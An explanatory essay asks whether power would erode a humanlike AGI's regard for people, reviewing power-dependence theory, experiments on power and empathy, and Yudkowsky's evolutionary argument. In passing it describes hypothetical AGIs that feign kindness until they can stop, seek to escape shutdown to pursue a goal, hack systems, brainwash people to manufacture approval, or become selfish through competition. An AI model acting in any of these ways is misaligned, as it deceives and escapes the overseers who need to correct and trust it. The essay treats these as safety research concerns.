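# Would power corrupt a humanlike AGI?

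## What the question is, and what kind of AGI it concerns

An old belief is that power makes rulers care less about the people under them. The same worry has come up about a humanlike artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI, which nobody has built yet, is a system that can figure things out and get things done as broadly as people can. A humanlike one would also have feelings for people somewhat like those that people have for one another. Suppose such a system starts out in a research laboratory. It needs the staff for electricity, hardware and much of what it knows, and it likes them and cares what they think of it. Some years later, it designs its own chips, runs its own power stations and understands most subjects better than anyone alive. Now that it needs nothing from the staff, does it still care about them as much as it did?

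In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, presents the problem as an argument between two sides of himself. The pessimist says that people start to behave badly when they hold unchecked power. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, who had plenty of power for thirty years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed "pretty sane and humble". One ruler is weak evidence, especially since Byrnes grants that Lee never had absolute power. Even a firm law about human rulers might not apply to an AGI. That depends on why power changes people, and on which of those reasons would also apply to a machine. The available support varies in strength and consists of experiments on people, a partly speculative model of how brains produce social feeling, and arguments about systems that do not exist.

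### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a system that does what human intelligence does using broadly the same algorithms, whether engineers copy them from the brain or discover them independently. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), a post in his introductory series, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that does not. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The other part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely specified by the genes. It runs some reflexes by itself and sends the learning part signals of reward and punishment, which shape what the animal comes to want. Byrnes calls the built-in sources of these signals innate drives. On his account, a squirrel's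 cortex and a human's cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the human's rewards high social standing, among many other things.

The small built-in part has no access to what the large part has learned. A brainstem contains no concept of debt, popularity or a colleague. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of the theory, gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. Something has to connect the learned idea of an admired scientist to a built-in punishment signal. Byrnes proposes a large set of learned predictors, called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to anticipate one of the built-in part's reactions. Once a predictor has learned which thoughts tend to precede a reaction, those thoughts alone can trigger it. His proposed circuit for sympathy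 works similarly.

The Asterisk essay describes the theory as far from validated in its details. It cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had packed many specific instructions into the built-in part of the brain, but the finding is little evidence of which social drives are among them.

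In a brain-like AGI, a reward function would take the place of the innate drives. This is code that scores what happens as good or bad, and programmers can put whatever they like in it. The whole design is called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The system builds a predictive model of the world, uses it to work out where possible plans would lead, and learns from reward which plans are worth pursuing. Byrnes sorts the possible contents of the reward function into three groups. The first contains drives, such as curiosity, that a mind may need to become intelligent at all. The second contains drives that most humans have but that aren't necessary for intelligence. He puts the social drives here, including those behind compassion, guilt and loyalty. His main evidence is the high-functioning sociopath, who can do mathematics and carry out elaborate plans while apparently missing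 some of the usual social drives. The third group contains everything else a programmer might invent, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that present language models get their abilities mainly by imitating human text, and pick up human-like habits in the process. A brain-like AGI would instead get its behaviour from reward. Watching people be kind would teach it that people are sometimes kind, but wouldn't make it kind unless its reward function made kindness attractive to it.

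Byrnes's "social-instinct AGI" path aims to make kindness attractive to the AGI. Researchers would first work out how the innate drives behind human social and moral feeling operate. They would then edit that set of drives, install it in an AGI, and let the AGI form its own goals through experience. Byrnes contrasts this with a "controlled AGI" path, on which designers decide what the AGI should be trying to do and try to instil that goal more or less directly. Since nobody would choose the AGI's goals on the social-instinct path, confidence in the AGI comes from understanding the process that produced them.

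The path is appealing because humans exist and some of them turn out well. But if the drives that make people kind also leave them open to corruption by power, an engineer who copies the kindness may copy the weakness too. Byrnes himself warns against slavish copying. Human drives have operated in human bodies and cultures, at human speed, and an AGI's situation would differ in all three respects. He would also leave out some drives, such as the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering. A humanlike AGI is a brain-like AGI that has some version of the human social drives, edited or not.

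### Power as dependence

Everyday speech treats power as something a person has, like height. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, called this a recurrent flaw in thinking about the subject. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and obey another, so that "X has power" means nothing until one adds over whom. He proposed to define power through dependence. A's dependence on B, written D(A on B), rises with how much A wants the things that B can grant or withhold, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. A's power over B, written P(A over B), is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's central claim sets the two equal, in both directions:

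P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

A's power advantage over B is how much B depends on A minus how much A depends on B. Two people who rely heavily and equally on each other both have a great deal of power, but neither has an advantage. Pratto (2020) describes this relational view as the predominant one in current research and also distinguishes mutual from asymmetric dependence. People who worry about rulers have asymmetric dependence in mind. Social power in this sense is control over what others need that makes them depend on the powerholder more than the powerholder depends on them.

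Power is different from status. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social hierarchy*, tie power to control over valued resources and status to respect from others. A customs officer whom everyone dislikes still has power because he can hold up a shipment, while a revered retired scientist may have very little.

Capability is also different from power, although discussions of AGI often conflate the two. A system might prove theorems no human can follow but run on a server that its owners can switch off, while its customers could buy the same service from a rival. Such a system would have little power over anyone, and its owners would have a good deal of power over it. If people came to rely on it for food, medicine and electricity, with no substitute available, and it gained control of its own energy supply, both terms in Emerson's subtraction would move in its favour, even if it became no more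 intelligent. If a dozen equally able AGIs competed to offer the same services, people would depend less on each one, which would reduce its power, at least until the AGIs began to act together.

Emerson's definition of power also covers force. People want to stay alive, so a system that could kill them and that they could not stop controls something they value. Byrnes makes a similar assumption, that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could disempower humanity if it wanted to. Emerson defines power as a potential, so such a system would have power over people even if it never demanded anything of them.

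Emerson's definition also complicates the phrase "needs nothing from them", because the things he says one party may want from another range from oil to "ego-support". An AGI with no material use for people might still want them to think well of it, and would then depend on them for that. Emerson says an unbalanced relation can move back towards balance when the stronger party comes to want more of what the weaker party can give, and he connects this with the giving of status. Giving an AGI a wish for human approval would build in such a desire from the start, but it is doubtful how much this would balance the relation. Byrnes's pessimist imagines a superintelligence that wants admiration and gets it by brainwashing people. An AGI that can manufacture approval no longer depends on people for it, because they can't withhold it.

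### What counts as corruption

In *The social distance theory of power*, Magee and Smith use the same definition to predict that unequal dependence makes the stronger party feel more distant from the weaker one than the weaker feels from the stronger. Corruption by power is also an effect on the powerholder, whose regard for others falls because they have power. Regard here means how much other people's welfare and wishes matter to the powerholder for their own sake. Conduct doesn't always reflect regard, and several things that look like corruption involve no fall in regard.

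One explanation is selection. Callous people may be better at winning high office, or keener to try, so rulers could be more callous than their subjects on average even if office had never changed anybody. Psychologists control for this by assigning power at random. In *Social Power Increases Interoceptive Accuracy* (2017), Moeini-Jazani, Knoeferle and colleagues had 135 students fill in a questionnaire that supposedly identified their role in a coming team task. In fact, chance decided who would be a manager, a subordinate or an equal colleague. Managers were told that they would judge a subordinate's work and decide the subordinate's share of a cash reward. Because the roles were random, any differences that appeared afterwards were unlikely to be due to the sort of person who seeks to be a manager.

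The researchers measured how accurately people sense their own heartbeats, which matters little here, but their design is widely used. It also shows how mild laboratory power can be. On a seven-point scale of how far they controlled the outcome, managers rated themselves 4.56 on average and equal colleagues 4.17. Running the electricity supply would involve far more power. Selection can also happen with AGIs. If the more ruthless of two AGIs earns more money, companies may deploy that one, without either AGI having changed.

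Power can also reveal motives that were already there. Someone who has behaved decently for fear of punishment, and who stops once nobody can punish him, has changed his conduct but not his regard for others. Some experimental evidence supports a related effect, in which power strengthens the influence of a person's existing traits. Moeini-Jazani and colleagues cite a negotiation study in which participants with power were guided more by their own cooperative or competitive leanings than by their opponent's reputation. The distinction is starker for an AGI. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a brain-like AGI without social drives would feign kindness and obedience until it had a chance to stop. Its makers might then mistakenly conclude that power had corrupted it. This mistake would hurt them, because they would look for whatever had spoiled a good motive when the AGI had never had one.

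Finally, corruption by power can be confused with seeking power as a means to a goal. Byrnes thinks that the earlier AGI, whose only drive is to raise a bank balance, would work well for a while. Then it would become capable enough to find strategies its programmers never intended, such as borrowing money or hacking the bank's website. In time it might try to escape human control, since people who can switch it off are an obstacle to a higher balance. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, because very different goals give an agent the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference. This AGI would seek power because of a goal it already had, whereas corruption is a change in what someone cares about that results from having power.

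### Three questions and three test cases

Psychologists and others have proposed several causes for the change in people who hold power. The powerful need other people less, so they have less reason to attend to them. They may also have too many people to attend to. They pursue rewards more readily and with fewer inhibitions, and nobody around them is in a position to object. Whether any of these causes would also affect an AGI depends on the answers to three questions.

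1. Would the condition that triggers the cause hold for the AGI? An executive with forty subordinates runs short of hours, but an AGI with computing power to spare might not.
2. Would the AGI contain the machinery that responds to the condition? Hunger makes people irritable because of how human bodies and brains are put together. A machine can run low on electricity without any counterpart of irritability, unless someone builds one in.
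3. Would the effect survive great intelligence and abundant resources? A false belief about one's subordinates might not last long in a mind that learns quickly. A change in what the mind wants could last indefinitely, since better knowledge of people does not by itself supply a reason to care about them.

A human cause of corruption applies to an AGI only if the answer to every question is yes, so one firm "no" rules it out. Ruling out all the human causes would still not show that an AGI would keep its regard for people, because it might lose that regard in a way that no human has ever been in a position to lose it.

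The answers also depend on what sort of mind is in question, and three cases mark out the range.

The kind of AGI closest to a human is an emulation, which is software that reproduces one particular person's brain from a detailed scan. Byrnes does not count emulations as brain-like AGI, which would learn from scratch, but they are a useful comparison because a faithful one would contain whatever machinery for corruption the original person had. Byrnes accordingly says that some of his worries about extreme imbalances of power also apply to emulations. He adds that it would be hard to get one running without dangerous long-term changes to its personality, which could make a kind person's copy unkind apart from any effect of power.

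The middle case is an AGI with selected social drives, which the social-instinct path would produce. Its designers have included something like sympathy and the wish for approval, and have left out spite. This is the hard case and the most important one for the question. Such an AGI starts with regard for people. Whether power could make it lose that regard depends on whether corruption in humans comes from a separate drive, which designers could omit, or from the same drives and learning processes that produce kindness.

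The AGI at the far end has no social drives at all. Byrnes expects developers to build this kind by default, because intelligence does not require social drives and nobody yet knows how to write them in code. Another of his essays is titled *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Power cannot corrupt such a system in the sense defined above, because the system has no regard for people to begin with. But while it needed people, it might treat them as well as the AGI with selected drives would.

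## How strong the evidence is that power lowers regard for others in humans

For more than fifty years, psychologists have run experiments that give people a little power. An early one seemed to confirm the old belief that power lowers regard for others, but the larger and more recent ones mostly haven't.

### Kipnis's supervisors

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis put 28 business students in charge of a simulated job. The students supervised subordinates from a distance, according to *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”* (MacLellan, 2013). Half of the students had institutional powers, such as raising or cutting pay and transferring people elsewhere, while the other half had to rely on persuasion.

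The students with powers used them freely. They tried to influence their subordinates 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts. Afterward, they rated their subordinates lower than the other supervisors did, and those who had intervened most often tended to give the worst ratings. Supervisors with powers usually attributed a subordinate's effort to something external, like pay, whereas those without powers were almost three times as likely to credit the subordinate's own motivation. When Kipnis asked the supervisors whether they would like to meet the subordinate for a coffee or a coke, 35% of those with powers said yes, compared with 79% of those without.

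These results suggest how power might lower regard for others without anyone becoming wicked. A supervisor offers a raise, the subordinate works harder, and the supervisor concludes that the money did it. The conclusion is partly reasonable, since the supervisor has poor evidence of how hard the subordinate would have worked without the raise. An AGI that could reward or coerce anyone would have the same problem, although it might be better at allowing for it. But Kipnis's data don't establish that each step causes the next, and the sample was small. Each group had only 14 supervisors, so the difference in willingness to meet comes down to about six people.

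MacLellan could find no published replication of Kipnis's study, and none of the nine specialists he wrote to knew of one. For his undergraduate thesis, he ran a pilot with business and international development students. They hardly ever used power, doing so in one of 16 leadership attempts when they had it and one of 12 when they didn't. Their ratings of their subordinates showed no clear difference between the two conditions. With only 28 attempts in all, the pilot was far too small to overturn Kipnis's findings. It also couldn't test how using power affects people, because its supervisors hardly used theirs.

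### Taking another person's point of view

Much of the later research primes people with the idea of power, rather than giving them any. Priming means bringing an idea to mind in the hope that it will influence what people do next. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues had participants write about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. They then tested participants' perspective-taking, which means working out what another person sees, knows or feels.

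In one test, participants drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those primed with high power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right from their own point of view and backwards to anyone facing them.

Another test examined whether people allow for what others don't know. It asked 42 undergraduates to imagine having a bad meal with a colleague at a restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emailed the friend that the meal was "marvelous, just marvelous". The participants knew that this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way to tell. High-power participants expected the friend to find the message less sincere than low-power participants did, with average ratings of 3.74 and 4.84. They had apparently overlooked that the friend wasn't at the dinner. In a further experiment, high-power participants were worse than a control group at recognising other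 people's emotional expressions.

Psychologists often express such differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For the restaurant task d was 0.77, which is large. But only 42 people took part, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.12 to 1.41.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the restaurant task with 2,969 people from 20 North American student pools and an online sample. This time the two averages were 3.75 and 3.80. The estimate of d fell to 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10, which rules out anything like the original effect for this task and this way of evoking power. Half-hearted writing is an unlikely explanation, because participants who wrote at greater length about their memory showed no larger effect. General inattention is also unlikely, since the same participants showed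 a strong Stroop effect, the delay in naming the colour of a word that spells out a different colour.

Ebersole and colleagues did not repeat the other tasks. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the task of drawing a letter on one's forehead, both in person and with online participants from the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample's results were in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio (1 means no difference) was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

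Experiments contradict each other on how power affects reading emotions. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2013) lists a later experiment that used the same emotion test as Galinsky's group and had people write about the same kind of memory, but found that power improved scores. The paper's table has sixteen results on power and understanding other people. Power helped in five, hurt in six and made no significant difference in five. Galinsky's group produced three of the six results where power hurt, and Schmid Mast's group produced three of the five where it helped.

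Bombari and colleagues suggest that some tests require mirroring, which means automatically imitating inside oneself what the other person feels, while others require deliberately inferring what is in the other person's mind. Power might improve one skill and impair the other. That could explain some of the disagreement, but hardly the opposite results on an identical test.

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is a better guide than a tally. Bombari and colleagues cite one by Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu, then awaiting publication, which found an average correlation of 0.07 between power and accuracy in reading people. The powerful were slightly more accurate, but power accounted for only about half of one per cent of the variation. The average also combines different kinds of accuracy. People whom experimenters had put in a high position remembered others' words better.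 In live conversations they judged their partners' feelings less well, but that result is doubtful because of problems with the method. One problem is that subordinates may be hard to read. In one study in the table, the superiors did badly because the subordinates' signals were ambiguous.

Even a firm result on perspective-taking wouldn't settle whether power lowers regard for others, because understanding people is different from caring about them. A con artist can be good at taking other people's perspectives, and a devoted parent can misread a teenager. A powerful person who stops noticing what others feel may treat them worse, but the remedy for that is information, which wouldn't help someone who already notices and doesn't care.

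### Helping, giving and concern

Experiments on how power affects what people do for others come closer to measuring regard. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants in all. The experimenters gave people a temporary sense of power and then measured prosocial behaviour, such as helping, donating and cooperating. Using a three-level meta-analysis, which allows for similarity among results from the same paper, Zhu and colleagues found no significant overall effect of power. The effect did not vary significantly with the participants' culture, the kind of behaviour, or whether the experimenters observed the behaviour or relied on participants' own reports.

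The average effect is near zero, but individual effects range from −2.20 (much less helpful) to 1.89 (much more helpful), a wider spread than chance alone would produce. This suggests that power has opposite effects in different experiments. Zhu and colleagues found two circumstances that seemed to matter. Power made participants more generous when other people could see their behaviour (0.75, on a scale close to d), but when nobody could, the average effect was −0.37, just short of statistical significance. Power also increased helping when an appeal stressed what the helper would gain (0.72), and had no clear effect when it stressed the benefit to others (−0.07).

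At face value, this describes someone who is generous in public and a little stingy in private. Power would have made that person want the rewards of giving more, including a good reputation, without making them care more about the recipients. Such a pattern would be worrying in an AGI that people could no longer observe, but the data behind it are thin. Only 23 of the 106 effects are definitely classified by visibility. Four of the ten visible effects form two pairs, each with one published and one unpublished effect that have the same group sizes and the same share of women. The same experiments may have been counted twice, and these four effects include the three largest of the ten.

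The list of experiments also has errors in about twenty rows, which pair a negative effect with a confidence interval centred on a positive number. Perhaps someone reversed the sign of the effect so that all the studies pointed the same way and forgot to reverse the interval. The reported averages are consistent with the negative signs. If the intervals are correct instead, the true average would lean towards powerful people being more helpful than others.

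A replication also found no statistically significant effect of power on empathic concern, which is concern for people in trouble as distinct from helping them. The SCORE project, which repeats published studies from across the social and behavioural sciences, repeated work from *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, a 2011 paper by Woltin and colleagues. The replication compared 136 people in a powerful condition with 129 in a powerless one, according to the replication atlas of FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research. Samples of that size would usually detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation, but they could easily miss a smaller one.

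### Brain responses to other people

Brain recordings might show that power dulls people's early, automatic reactions to others, even when their behaviour doesn't show it. Tobore (2023), in *On power and its corrupting effects*, cites an experiment by Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi on motor resonance, the tendency of some brain pathways to become active both when we do something and when we watch someone else do it. The experiment used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch. The twitch is usually larger while the person watches someone else use the same muscle. Resonance was weaker in high-power participants than in low-power ones, and appeared to fall steadily as power rose.

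Tobore presents weaker motor resonance in high-power participants as one possible neural mechanism behind the way powerful people treat others. However, motor resonance is very different from kindness. A goalkeeper, for example, follows a striker's leg closely without wishing him well. Weaker resonance might mean only that the high-power participants paid less attention to what they were watching.

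Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others’ Pain*, studied something closer to sympathy. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 38 students, 19 of whom had written about having power and 19 about lacking it, as they looked at photographs of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations. The painful photographs produced a different response from the harmless ones, beginning about a fifth of a second after they appeared. If power reduced empathy, this difference should have been smaller in the high-power group. Power did not significantly change the difference at any stage, and the two groups rated the pictured injuries as similarly painful.

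The abstract does report one effect of power, a stronger early response to all the pictures, painful or not, but this effect fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The researchers had also planned to measure the average size of the brain response, but switched to its peak for this component after seeing the data. Finding no effect on empathy isn't strong evidence that power leaves empathy unchanged either, because with 19 people in a group, only a large effect would probably show up.

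### Remembered power and held power

The same study gives a reason to doubt that writing about a memory of power can substitute for having power, since the writing evidently did little to make people feel powerful. Independent readers scored the high-power essays at 5.7 out of 7 for power and the low-power essays at 2.8. The two groups of writers differed by only 0.7 of a point in their own sense of power, measured on a similar scale, and the readers' scores were almost unrelated to how powerful the writers felt, with a correlation of 0.08.

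Bombari and colleagues point out that experimenters don't control how participants recall an experience of power or powerlessness. Some may focus on the situation and others on how it felt physically, and either focus could carry over into the next task. The usual comparison between people who recall power and people who recall powerlessness is also ambiguous, because the two groups may differ only because feeling powerless makes people watchful.

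Recalling an experience of power also doesn't make anyone depend on the participant, so he has no power in Emerson's sense. Nobody flatters him or carries out his orders, and he doesn't learn what he can get away with. The exercise takes only a few minutes, which is too short for him to gradually develop a habit of command.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison shows that priming can't explain all the null results. Experiments that changed participants' actual position, for instance by giving them a role with control over others, averaged −0.10 across 29 effects. Experiments that relied on recalled or imagined experience averaged −0.03 across 66. Neither average differs significantly from zero, or from the other. However, laboratory roles are also brief and mild, and give participants no control over anyone's livelihood.

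Workplace experiments are more realistic. In *Being the boss is not always good*, an article on a London School of Economics blog, Foulk describes a field experiment with 108 managers and other leaders over ten workdays. On half of those days, they did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful. Foulk concludes that power taints how people deal with others. Selection can't explain the result, because the experiment compares each participant's days with and without the exercise. But the participants were bosses on all ten days, so the experiment can't show what becoming a boss does to a person.

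Evidence from real promotions is complicated because they usually bring both power over other people and more control over one's own life. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* links anti-social tendencies such as aggression and exploitation only to power over others. An AGI could have either without the other. For example, one that generated its own electricity and supplied nobody else would be independent of people without having power over them. If the distinction holds, independence by itself would harm the AGI's regard for people less than control over their electricity would.

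No experiment comes close to the case that people fear most, decades of absolute power over a country, because nobody can assign such power at random. The studies make it unlikely that a short, mild experience of power reliably lowers regard for others. Long, unchecked power could still have a large effect, since the studies include almost none of the conditions that might produce one, such as years without being contradicted. Anyone who expects such an effect in an AGI needs to explain what would cause it, because the experiments don't establish a general law that could be extended to AGI.

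### Power as an amplifier

The mixed results would make sense if power affected people differently. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, observe that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but that its consequences aren't predictably negative. They cite an experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), which MacLellan describes. The researchers chose students using a questionnaire about relationships. Some had a communal orientation, which ties power to responsibility for others, and the rest had an exchange orientation, which treats power more as a means to one's own ends. Each student then divided a set of tasks between themselves and other participants, who were absent. Exchange-oriented students gave more of the work to the absent participants, while communal students took more of it themselves.

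The experiment fits an amplification view, in which power strengthens the influence of whatever aims a person already has. If power simply lowered regard for others, the communal students should also have taken the lighter load. In the negotiation study that Moeini-Jazani and colleagues cite, people with power followed their own cooperative or competitive leanings, which also fits this view.

Côté and colleagues (2011) applied the idea to reading emotions, arguing that power strengthens the link between how much people care about others and how accurately they read them. In their experiment listed by Bombari and colleagues, participants in high-power and low-power roles watched videotaped interactions and judged the feelings of the people in them. Power on its own made no significant difference. Amplification would produce this result in a sample with both caring and uncaring people, because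 improvements in some would cancel out losses in others. Similarly, in the meta-analysis of accuracy, dominant people who were empathic and responsible read others better than dominant people who were egoistic and aggressive. Dominance there is a personality trait, though, so the comparison can't show that power caused the difference.

Other studies suggest that power weakens outside influences on people, for better or worse. Live Science's *Power Doesn't Corrupt, Study Suggests* reports experiments in which students primed with power relied more on their own views and less on other people's. Tobore cites brain-imaging work in which power made people less bothered by receiving more than others. Activity also fell in a brain region that restrains self-interest, and it fell most in people who were already selfish.

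Bombari and colleagues describe a model by Hirsh and colleagues that explains how amplification could work. People usually have several competing responses to a situation. Power reduces the competition, so they act more readily on the strongest one. Powerful people therefore follow the situation's cues when those are strong, and their own dispositions otherwise. On this model, a kind person might still behave harshly in a position that rewards harshness, which would be hard to distinguish from corruption.

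The evidence for the amplification view is weaker than the view's plausibility might suggest. The view that power affects caring and selfish people differently posits an interaction, meaning that one factor changes the effect of another. Interactions generally take larger samples to detect than simple differences do. Ebersole and colleagues tested three interactions from other areas of psychology and found none of them, although they did find the simpler effects in the same experiments. The view is also easy to fit to events afterwards, because one can always propose that a powerful person who behaved badly was bad already. A fair test would measure people's aims first, assign real power at random to several hundred of them, and predict in advance who will become kinder and who will become harsher.

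Whether power corrupts or amplifies existing motives matters for an AGI with selected social drives. If power itself lowers regard for others, even an AGI that starts out kind would need safeguards as it gained power. If power amplifies existing motives, it would help that the designers had included sympathy and left out spite. A risk would remain, because the AGI would have several motives, as people do. It might want to complete a large project, want people to approve of it, and be somewhat reluctant to hurt those who are in the way. On Hirsh's model, power would make it act more often on whichever motive was strongest. It could be just as reluctant to hurt people as it was in the laboratory and still do so every time they were in the project's way.

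## Whether corruption by power needs a dedicated instinct

Even without firm experimental results, human evolution might give a reason to expect that power corrupts people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, made this case in two October 2008 essays. He used it first to explain why rulers go bad, then to argue that a well-designed AI would not. His argument has three steps.

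1. Among our ancestors, people who gained power and exploited it left more offspring than people who gained power and didn't exploit it.
2. Humans therefore have a specific adaptation, with its own circuits in the brain, that makes power feel good and its abuse seem right.
3. An AI will not have this tendency unless someone puts those circuits into it.

### The honest revolutionary

Yudkowsky considers a man who wants to become chief of a tribe so that he can take more wives and give his own children extra meat. The man can't campaign on that promise, and people are not good enough liars for him to hide his motive reliably. But a man who sincerely believes that the present chief is corrupt, and that the tribe needs a new one, has no such motive to hide. Once he is in charge, he finds that he enjoys power, and it seems only fair to him that he should get some reward for his work and that his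 children should come first. He behaves this way, without ever having planned to, because he descends from people who did the same and had many children.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, concludes that people who feel that seizing power would be good for everyone should distrust that feeling. He recommends a flat rule against cheating to get power, even when cheating seems likely to benefit the tribe, because the brain making that estimate stands to gain. He wouldn't impose the same rule on a society of AIs whose estimates were accurate.

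If he is right about humans, testing a humanlike mind before trusting it with power would be of limited use. A perfect lie detector would find good intentions, because the mind's intentions would be good at that point. This differs from the problem of an AGI that feigns kindness until it can safely stop, which at least has a hidden plan to find.

Yudkowsky's direct evidence for the circuit is a feeling he once had while writing about what it was like to be the subject of a reporter's hostile article. It occurred to him that he could now tell only his own side and make the reporter look bad without being challenged. The thought alone gave him a rush of pleasure, which he compares to the pleasure of discovery or altruism. He sat still and resisted it, and after a few minutes it faded.

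Yudkowsky's recollection alone can't establish where the pleasure came from. He was imagining the embarrassment of someone who had hurt him, so he may have been enjoying the prospect of revenge or looking forward to his readers' sympathy, or both. On Byrnes's model, a learned predictor could make either prospect pleasant without any circuit for power. Yudkowsky reports that the trigger was the idea that no one would object, which points more towards power, though revenge is also more attractive when it carries no risk.

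### Did abusing power pay?

There is some evidence that competition among ancestral men had large reproductive stakes. *The Importance of Physical Strength to Human Males* (Sell, Hone and Pound, 2012) cites genetic and anthropological work indicating that the number of offspring varied more among men than among women, with a few men having a great many children and others none. It also reports that violence between men has accounted for more than 30% of male deaths in some recent foraging societies. A chief who took extra wives could have gained a lot under such conditions. However, neither finding shows that the men with the most children got them by abusing power.

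Many hunter-gatherer bands have no chief. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), argues that such bands are egalitarian because their members work to keep them that way. When a man boasts or starts giving orders, the others mock or ignore him. If he persists, they may drive him out, and occasionally they kill him. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the many hold down the few who would like to dominate. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he didn't know about egalitarian bands when he first thought of his explanation, in about 1995. An important objection, he says, is that his explanation has to be retold in terms of the kinds of power that hunter-gatherers actually had.

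Boehm's account is compatible with a dedicated instinct. Bands would not need to restrain would-be dominators if nobody wanted to dominate. But where open abuse could get a man killed, natural selection might have favoured men who were modest while others could punish them and exploitative when others couldn't. Absolute power would then bring the tendency out in full, but ordinary life seldom would, and a ten-minute laboratory exercise would hardly bring it out at all. The weak experimental results fit this explanation, but they also fit the view that no such tendency exists, so they aren't evidence for the instinct.

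Some notorious rulers don't fit the original evolutionary explanation well. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that Hitler and Stalin had nearly total power and used it to gain more power and hurt supposed enemies, rather than for comfort or large families. The reader suggested that evolved desires may misfire at this scale because no ancestor ever ruled more than a few thousand people. With that addition, though, the explanation covers both self-indulgent and austere tyrants and predicts little about either.

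### From a payoff to a circuit

Even if abusing power benefits the people who do it, it doesn't follow that humans have dedicated brain circuits for it. Reading is useful and very widespread, yet nobody thinks we evolved a reading instinct. People learn to read with abilities that evolved for other purposes, and they might learn to abuse power in the same way.

Another reader proposed how that could happen. Bored animals learn to play annoying games with their trainers, because almost any activity of the right difficulty is rewarding if it gets a striking response. A clerk who sends people away to fill in a form again may be playing a similar game. Humans also test what they can get away with, and a person with power keeps finding that he can get away with more than he thought. The same reader doubted that genes specify anything as elaborate as a taste for ruling, given that baboons and toddlers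 have to learn even to hide.

Other readers thought power could corrupt people without changing their motives. One observed that doing favours for friends makes a builder a good friend but a politician corrupt. This is one reason powerful people do more harm, but it doesn't require them to care less about others. Another described morality as a way of settling conflicts among people of roughly equal power. Someone much stronger than everyone else has less need to compromise, whatever his psychology. A third noted that rulers no longer have anyone above them to question what they do.

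A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that learning needs something to learn from, which on Byrnes's model is ultimately a reward from some innate drive. The disagreement is then about whether power is attractive because of a drive specifically for power or because it happens to serve some other drive, such as curiosity or the wish for approval.

Whether corruption by power needs a dedicated instinct matters to an AGI's designer. The designer could omit a drive for power, but curiosity, on Byrnes's account, may be indispensable. If curiosity leads people to find out how far they can push others around, a brain-like AGI would probably be tempted to do the same, even without a drive for power. Sympathy might hold the AGI back, as it does most people.

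### An AI without the circuit

Yudkowsky is most confident about AI. He says that if a Friendly AI, meaning one with reliably good goals, became corrupted by power, it would be "like it starting to bleed red blood". An AI has no blood because nobody built it with any, and he thinks it would lack the tendency to become corrupt for the same reason. The comparison holds if the evolved circuit is the only cause of corruption, but if learning or circumstances can also cause it, an AI without the circuit could still become corrupt.

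In the comments on *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Phil Goetz asked whether power might corrupt because of general game theory, which would apply just as much to AIs that compete with one another. Another commenter replied that an AI could act ruthlessly when that was useful and then stop, without acquiring a ruthless character. Goetz answered that the problem is the same whether a behaviour evolved or an AI worked it out in a millisecond. That is true for the victims, but an AI that reasons its way to ruthlessness need not care any less about people than before, and changing its circumstances might be enough to change its behaviour.

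Competition could also change the AIs themselves. Dan Hendrycks expects natural selection to make AIs selfish, because AIs differ from one another, some will spread more widely than others, and their successors will inherit their features. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that this is natural selection in a minimal sense, but deny that it has to produce selfishness. They argue that animal breeders also decide which individuals reproduce and can select for docility. Developers who understand what they are selecting could do the same, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

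This limits Yudkowsky's reassurance about AI. A love of power won't spontaneously appear in carefully written code, but it could appear after many generations of AGIs copying and altering themselves while competing for resources. People would be least able to prevent this once the AGIs no longer depended on them.

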